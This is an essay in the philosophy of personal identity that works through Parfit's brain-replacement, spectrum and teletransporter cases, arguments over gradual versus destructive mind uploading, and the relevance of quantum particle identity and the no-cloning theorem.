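A thing may not need to keep working, or even stay in one piece, to persist. Parfit imagines a gold watch that spends a month in pieces on a repairer's shelf. The watch may still exist during that month, or it may stop existing and come back, but either way the owner collects the watch he had as a boy. Peter Unger thinks that people, unlike watches and ships, cannot survive complete disassembly. Rovane (1994), in *Peter Unger Identity, Consciousness and Value*, explains that the planks of a dismantled ship may still have some capacity to work together as a ship, whereas the scattered matter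 of a brain may have no capacity for thought at all. Patients whose brain activity stops when surgeons cool them are not a counterexample, because their brains stay in one piece.

Unger also argues that the pace of replacement matters, because a mind needs a highly integrated system and a new part needs time to be assimilated into it. A ship's parts are less closely integrated, so a shipwright can replace them faster. A copy has no older parts to absorb the new ones. Someone who thinks that copying preserves a person could answer that assimilation is only the body's way of getting each part into working order, and that a sufficiently precise machine could get the parts working without it.

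The requirement of a continuous path comes from what Parfit calls the standard view of physical objects. If a red billiard ball is the white one he played with last year, a continuous line through space and time must connect the two, with a ball at every point. The ball's existence at each point must be partly due to its existence just before. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, calls causation that stays within a single object "immanent" and uses it to explain why nobody could bring back a Michelangelo statue that had crumbled to dust centuries ago. Even if sculptors put all the original matter back in the same arrangement, the result would be a replica, because too little of its present state would be due to the earlier statue through immanent causation.

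A copy of a person owes its state to the original, but the influence passes through a scanner and a record. A statue carved from a digital scan of another statue also owes its shape partly to the original, but that isn't enough to make it the original, and no museum would exhibit it as such. Defenders of copying have to explain why people are different, perhaps by saying that a person's mental life matters more than the thing that has it.

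The number of successors is the least useful way to distinguish metabolism from copying. A machine that makes one copy could make two, but even without a machine, an amoeba produces two successors when it divides, and a person's brain might divide too. Under the non-branching rule, the original would not survive in any of these cases, whether or not they involved copying.

### Parfit's two brain operations

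In an unpublished draft, Thomas Nagel proposed that he was essentially his brain, partly because he thought that what mattered would be lost if someone destroyed his brain and made a replica. Parfit replied by describing two operations that make the difference between survival and replication much smaller.

All the cells in my brain have a defect that will eventually kill me, but a surgeon can replace them with new cells that are exactly like the old ones except for the defect. In Case One, the surgeon performs a hundred operations, each time removing a hundredth of my brain and inserting a replica. In Case Two, the surgeon removes all hundred parts first and then inserts all hundred replicas.

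Parfit assumes that a brain, like a ship, can survive having its components gradually replaced. In Case One, each replica part spends some time joined to what then counts as the person's brain and so becomes part of it, which means the brain survives. In Case Two, no brain is left to join by the time the first replica part goes in, so the person's brain has ceased to exist.

He compares this with a club whose fifty members all want to leave. Fifty other people want to join, but the club's rules allow it to admit a new member only in the presence of forty-nine existing ones. If newcomers replace the members one at a time, the club survives with an entirely new membership. If all fifty members leave at once, nobody can admit the newcomers and the club ends.

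In both cases, the patient who wakes up has all my memories and the same kind of brain, made of the same new parts. Only the order of the removals and insertions differs. If I am my brain, and what matters is whether I survive, then this order would have to be the difference between life and death. Parfit can't believe that it is, so he concludes that either identity is not what matters or I am not my brain.

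Unger's view supports the opposite conclusion. In Case One, each new part has older parts to join, and it has time to become integrated with them if the operations are far enough apart. In Case Two, the surgeon takes apart everything that could support a mind, and no person survives that. According to the abstract of Unger (1990), in *Précis of Identity, consciousness and value*, Parfit and several others "vastly" underrate physical continuity.

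The case for Unger depends on what happens between the operations, which Parfit does not describe. If they are a month apart, I go home, meet people and learn things, and the old parts of my brain influence the new ones by working with them, so the finished brain is largely the product of its own earlier activity. If all hundred operations happen within a minute while I am unconscious, the surgeon supplies almost everything, as in Case Two, and the order of removal and insertion looks as trivial as Parfit says. Ordinary metabolism is further from Case Two than either version, because the body makes its own replacement parts.

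Nagel could also reply, much as Johnston does, that identity matters in every case except division, which is an exception because the brain continues in two halves. Parfit grants that this reply has some force, but answers that anyone who allows one exception will find it hard to explain why Case Two isn't another.

### The physical spectrum and the combined spectrum

The two operations replace the whole brain, but Parfit also considers cases where surgeons replace only part of a person at once. In what he calls the physical spectrum, they replace anywhere from none to all of the cells in my brain and body with exact duplicates. I clearly survive if they replace none, but if they replace all of them, they destroy me and build a replica. Since the duplicates are exact, the patient who wakes up always has my memories and character.

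If the replica at the far end would not be me, what should I think about an operation that replaces 30, 50 or 70 per cent of my cells? Parfit considers three answers:

| Answer | Physical spectrum | Combined spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| The patient is always me | Most people find this the least implausible answer | Impossible, because the last patient is a copy of someone else |
| There is a sharp borderline | A few cells make the difference between life and death, and nobody could find out which | The same, with one small mental change as well |
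| Some cases in the middle have no answer | Parfit's answer for those who think that survival requires physical continuity | Parfit's answer for everyone who rejects souls |

No experiment could locate the borderline, because every patient would wake up believing that he was me, as would a mere replica. One could say that the patient is me in all of these cases, so that psychological continuity is enough for survival, but he can't be me in every case of the combined spectrum. There, the replacement cells are increasingly unlike mine and more like those of the film star Greta Garbo at the age of 30. After a small operation, the patient has lost a few of my memories, has acquired a few of hers and enjoys acting. At the far end, surgeons destroy my body and make a replica of Garbo, who obviously isn't me.

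In the middle, a patient might have half my cells and a jumble of both sets of memories. Parfit thinks the question "Will that be me?" then has no answer, as with the club that stopped meeting. People could still choose an answer, but they would not be discovering it. For legal purposes, for example, someone might decide that an audio system is the same if its new parts cost less than half the original price.

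Someone who believes in souls can accept a sharp borderline, since a soul is either there or not. Parfit replies that such souls might have left evidence. For example, surgeons replacing more and more of a patient's brain with dissimilar cells might have found that the patient stayed mentally the same until a critical point, when the old psychology vanished completely. But what we know about brain damage suggests that mental connections can be lost gradually.

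Other philosophers hold that even vague words have sharp boundaries, though nobody can know where they are, so removing one particular grain turns a heap into something else. If they are right, the combined spectrum has a sharp boundary too. But it would fall between two operations that differ by only a few cells and one trivial mental change, and it would be strange to welcome one as a cure and fear the other as death. The spectrum is therefore a better argument that identity is unimportant than that it is sometimes indefinite.

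This doesn't make survival doubtful in ordinary life, because the spectrum concerns how much surgeons replace in a single operation. A body that replaces its parts a few at a time repeatedly goes through something like the cases at the near end, where surgeons replace only a few parts, and never a case in the middle, where they replace about half at once.

### The teletransporter

Parfit's best-known example is a machine that sends people to Mars by radio. I enter a cubicle on Earth and press a green button. A scanner destroys my brain and body while recording the exact states of all my cells. Three minutes later the signal reaches Mars, where another machine builds a body exactly like mine from new matter. The man who wakes up there remembers pressing the button and still has the cut on his lip from this morning's shave.

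The 2020 PhilPapers survey asked philosophers whether a person would survive teletransportation, in which the body is rebuilt from new matter. Of those who answered, 35.2 per cent accepted or leaned towards survival and 40.1 per cent towards death. On a separate question about mind uploading, in which a digital emulation replaces the brain, 27.5 per cent favoured survival and 54.2 per cent death. The difference suggests that some philosophers think a person could survive in new matter but doubt that a person could be digital, though fewer people answered the question about uploading.

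Parfit then changes the story to what he calls the Branch-Line Case. I press the button as usual, but nothing seems to happen. An attendant explains that a new scanner records people without destroying them, and that if I wait I can talk to myself on Mars. But the scanner has damaged my heart, and I will die within a few days. On the screen my replica tries to console me. He loves my wife, will look after my children and intends to finish my book. It seems clear that my replica isn't me, because if I pinch myself, he feels nothing.

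Many people take the new version to show what was wrong with the original one:

1. When the scanner leaves me alive, the man on Mars is not me.
2. The machine on Mars does exactly the same thing when the scanner destroys me.
3. Destroying me cannot turn the man on Mars into me.
4. So the man on Mars is not me when the scanner destroys me either.

A psychological theorist can deny the third premise, because the non-branching rule makes the absence of a rival part of what it takes to be me. But Olson's *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism* points out an awkward result of the rule, which is that even a scan that left the original unharmed would be fatal if it produced a replica. For all anyone knows, Martians could be doing this to Olson in the middle of a sentence. The theorist could add that the person with the original body takes priority, but would then have to explain why the body matters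 here if it didn't matter when the machine destroyed it.

Parfit accepts that my replica is not me in the Branch-Line Case. He thinks that when the scanner destroys me, saying of my replica "he is me" or "he is only exactly like me" describes the same outcome in different words. He also claims that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, and that even dying on the Branch Line, while a replica carries on, is not nearly as bad as ordinary death. This last claim is the hardest part of his view to accept, because a man with a few days to live will still lose consciousness forever, and Parfit admits that his replica's kind words don't console him much.

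The replica's belief that he is the original person can't settle whether he is, because he would believe it even if he were someone else, like the last soul in Kant's series. In Parfit's example, a person thinks "Snow is falling" just before pressing the button, and the replica wakes up seeming to remember having just had that thought himself.

Olson raises a different difficulty, which arises even with only one copy. He imagines that someone scanned Wittgenstein's brain shortly before his death in 1951. The British Wittgenstein Society wants a replica to question about his work, but does not want to bring back the man himself. The Austrian Wittgenstein Society wants the real Wittgenstein back to attract tourists. If a person can return by means of a scan, each society should be able to get what it wants, but both would have to do exactly the same thing. There would then be no difference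 between restoring a person and making a replica of him.

A convinced pattern theorist could say that there is no difference and the British are worrying about nothing. But anyone who says this can no longer reassure a nervous traveller that the machine will deliver him and not just a copy.

### Uploading all at once or neuron by neuron

Uploading would mean moving a person from a brain to a computer. Transhumanists, who hope to use technology to escape the limits of human biology, expect an uploaded person to be free of disease and ageing. In destructive uploading, technicians would preserve and scan the brain, destroying it in the process, and then run a simulation of it. In gradual uploading, they would replace the neurons one at a time with artificial devices that do the same work. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky described an early version of gradual uploading in *The Society of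 Mind*. In the chapter *Individual Identities*, he imagines someone secretly replacing the boards of a boat, and then someone replacing the cells of a brain with specially designed parts.

Whether a computer could be conscious is a separate question. Even if it could, it might be conscious as someone else.

David Chalmers argued in 2010 that gradual uploading is "the safest method". If replacing 1 per cent of a man's brain preserves him, and so does replacing the next 1 per cent, after a hundred steps the man with the fully artificial brain is still the original, because identity is transitive. His stream of consciousness might also continue throughout. Chalmers noticed that the same reasoning could be used to defend faster methods, since the steps could take months, minutes or fractions of a second.

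Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that anyone who would accept gradual uploading should also accept destructive scan-and-copy. They assume that both methods produce physically identical artificial brains. To link the two, they imagine instantaneous replacement, in which tiny devices learn what each neuron does and then all take over at the same moment.

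To connect instantaneous replacement with a scan, they consider distance. A copy made from a scan is some way from the original brain, but even a device beside a neuron is 10 to 100 microns from it, centre to centre. It would be arbitrary to say that a person could survive a move of 50 microns but not of five metres. They add that the tiny moves in gradual replacement total hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. For 86 billion neurons, moves of 10 microns would indeed add up to 860 kilometres, but this total is irrelevant because each move is still only 10 microns, just as nobody travels a kilometre when a thousand people each step one metre to the left.

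Wiley and Koene connect instantaneous with gradual replacement by considering speed. Gradual replacement would have to be fairly fast. A 100-day procedure would replace 10,000 neurons a second, day and night, and a one-day procedure would replace a million a second. Wiley and Koene see no reason why the person should survive at one speed and die at a slightly higher one when the finished brain is the same. They also cannot make sense of a brain that contains 30 per cent of the original person and 70 per cent of a new one. They conclude that speed makes no difference, and that believing in some undetectable link between speed and identity is needlessly complicated.

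This argument looks like the puzzle about removing grains from a heap, where a series of harmless steps leads to the false conclusion that the last grain is still a heap. Wiley and Koene answer that everyone agrees the last grain is not a heap, whereas nobody can assume that an upload from a scan is a different person. That is fair, but it shows only that the argument's conclusion might be true. The argument still relies on the principle that many small differences never add up to one that matters, and that principle is unreliable because it fails for heaps.

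Weber objects that the argument would also apply to trees and cars. A car can have all its parts replaced over many years of servicing, but if mechanics threw away every part on the same day and built the same model from new ones, the owner would have a new car. The same thing happens to the parts in both cases, but Weber denies that the distinction is just a human prejudice about speed. On Weber's account, speed is only a sign of how far the object has caused its own later states. During gradual replacement, the remaining parts do much to keep the object going at each stage, whereas replacing everything at once leaves no old parts to do this.

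Weber shows that someone can consistently accept gradual uploading and reject destructive uploading, because they differ in more than speed. But the difference he identifies is a matter of degree, so he still needs to say how much of a brain's later state must come from the brain itself, and any cutoff would be as hard to defend as one based on speed. Wiley and Koene's appeal to the likeness of the finished brains is weaker still. Two statues can match atom for atom even if Michelangelo carved only one of them, and only that one is his because of its history.

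Some of Olson's doubts do not depend on how fast the replacement happens. In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, he notes that if uploading moved me into a computer, the computer could not be the person. Otherwise there would be two people, one who used to be a human being and one who used to be an unintelligent machine, both with my memories and neither able to tell which he was. At most I would somehow "inhabit" the hardware. In *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, Olson (2022) questions whether transferring information could move a human being anywhere.

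When someone moves a file to another computer, the second machine writes the same sequence of data and the first usually deletes its own. People call it the same file because they care about the text, which is a type that can have many copies. Nobody could move the Rosetta Stone to another museum this way. Craftsmen could carve another stone from a perfect scan, but it would still be a different stone, even if the first were destroyed. If I am a particular thing made of matter, sending information about me can't move me either.

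In an abstract that The New Atlantis quotes, the philosopher Patrick Hopkins, himself a transhumanist, similarly complains that talk of "transferring" a mind treats it as the functional equivalent of a soul. A reply published by IEET, an institute sympathetic to transhumanism, is that what matters for consciousness may be an abstract pattern that could be separable from the brain. That might show that a computer could have a mind like mine, but not that the mind would be mine, just as two performances of the same dance are separate events.

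The theory of temporal parts offers a better defence of uploading. On that theory, a person is a series of stages, and such a series can begin in a brain and continue in a computer. The earlier stages stay where they were, so nothing has to travel. But another series ends with the brain, and the defender must explain why the person is the longer series. The usual explanation is psychological continuity, which raises all the problems of branching again.

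*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* questions why anyone should want to be uploaded. Transhumanists must explain why we should care about surviving as a pattern if that is all a person is, or how anyone could survive being uploaded if a person is something more. They might also defend their project without promising that any of us would survive to benefit from it.

### Particles without identities

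Someone might try to avoid these disputes by appealing to physics. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms* (2008) that the distinction between "my" atoms and others exactly like them has no basis in quantum mechanics. On this view, a copy's atoms could not make it any less me than the original.

The evidence comes from the way quantum mechanics counts possibilities. Two coins tossed at random can land in four equally likely ways, two of which give one head and one tail, so a mixed result occurs half the time. Suppose instead that two photons of the same kind can each be in either of two states. Swapping them makes no physical difference, so there is only one way for them to be in different states, and only three possibilities in total. If these are equally likely, the photons are in different states a third of the time. Experiments confirm predictions based on this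 way of counting. Electrons follow different rules, but swapping them does not produce a new possibility either.

Steven French and Décio Krause explain in *Identity in Physics* (2006) that quantum mechanics doesn't settle whether particles have identities. Particles of one kind may not be individuals. Or each may be an individual, but the laws of nature allow pairs to be only in states that stay physically the same when the two particles are swapped. Both accounts predict the same results, so experiments can't show which is correct.

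Even if Yudkowsky is right about particles, he has mainly strengthened the case that a person can survive without keeping the same atoms, which the body's turnover of matter already supports. This answers the objection that a copy isn't the original person because its atoms are different. But hardly any philosopher who denies that people survive teletransportation makes that objection, since it would also imply that nobody survives the ordinary replacement of their matter. Unger and Weber object to how the copy was made, and the identity of particles doesn't affect whether a brain kept working or absorbed its new parts. A brain on Earth and a brain on Mars can also easily be told apart by their positions, unlike two photons that share a region of space.

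### What the no-cloning theorem rules out

Another result from physics, the no-cloning theorem, seems to favour the opposite side. In 1982, William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, showed that no machine can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state and leave the original intact.

The proof is short. Let *a* and *b* be two different states of a particle, and suppose that a machine can copy each of them onto a blank particle. It turns *a* into the pair *aa*, and *b* into the pair *bb*. A particle can also be in a combination of the two, *a* + *b*. Quantum processes act on each part of a combination separately, so, leaving out the numbers that fix the probabilities, the machine produces

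*aa* + *bb*.

But two perfect copies of the combination would be

(*a* + *b*)(*a* + *b*) = *aa* + *ab* + *ba* + *bb*.

The machine has left out *ab* and *ba*, so it has not made a copy. A machine can therefore copy some states it is designed for, but not every state it might receive.

If being a particular person required having that person's exact quantum state, the no-cloning theorem would rule out Parfit's Branch-Line Case, in which the original person survives alongside the replica. Physicists can transfer a quantum state from one particle to another, but doing so destroys the state in the original particle, so a teletransporter that worked this way could not leave the original person behind.

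But a person can hardly need to keep an exact quantum state, because heat and breathing constantly change the state of the brain. Parfit's scanner records the states of cells, which is far less detail, and the theorem doesn't prevent machines from copying that kind of information, as computers do all the time. Scott Aaronson speculated in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) that some details of a brain that affect behavior might be impossible to copy for quantum reasons. If so, no copy could be accurate enough to behave exactly as the original would. So far there is no good evidence that brains depend on such details.

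### Why two copies remain two

Suppose copying works perfectly and the machine on Mars makes two replicas of me at the same moment, one in the left-hand cubicle and one in the right. They are qualitatively identical, down to the cut on the lip. They are still two people, because only one is in the left-hand cubicle, and by Leibniz's Law one thing can't both be there and not be there. If an attendant pinches one, only that one feels it. Within a second they are no longer exactly alike, because they are looking at different walls.

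This would still be true if particles had no identities. In the formal theory that French and Krause discuss, a collection can have a definite number of members even if there is no fact about which is which. So there can be two electrons even if neither is an individual. Two people can also be told apart by their locations and histories.

Wiley and Koene accept that there would be two people, but suggest that the original has split into descendants with equal claims to have been him. That may describe well how the replicas are related to me, but they can't each be numerically identical to me, because they would then be identical to each other. Wiley and Koene also compare a mind to a book, which can exist in many copies and survives when one of them burns, because "the book" means the text. But a text doesn't feel anything, and if I am the man in the Branch-Line Case whose heart is failing,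 I am in the position of the copy that burns.
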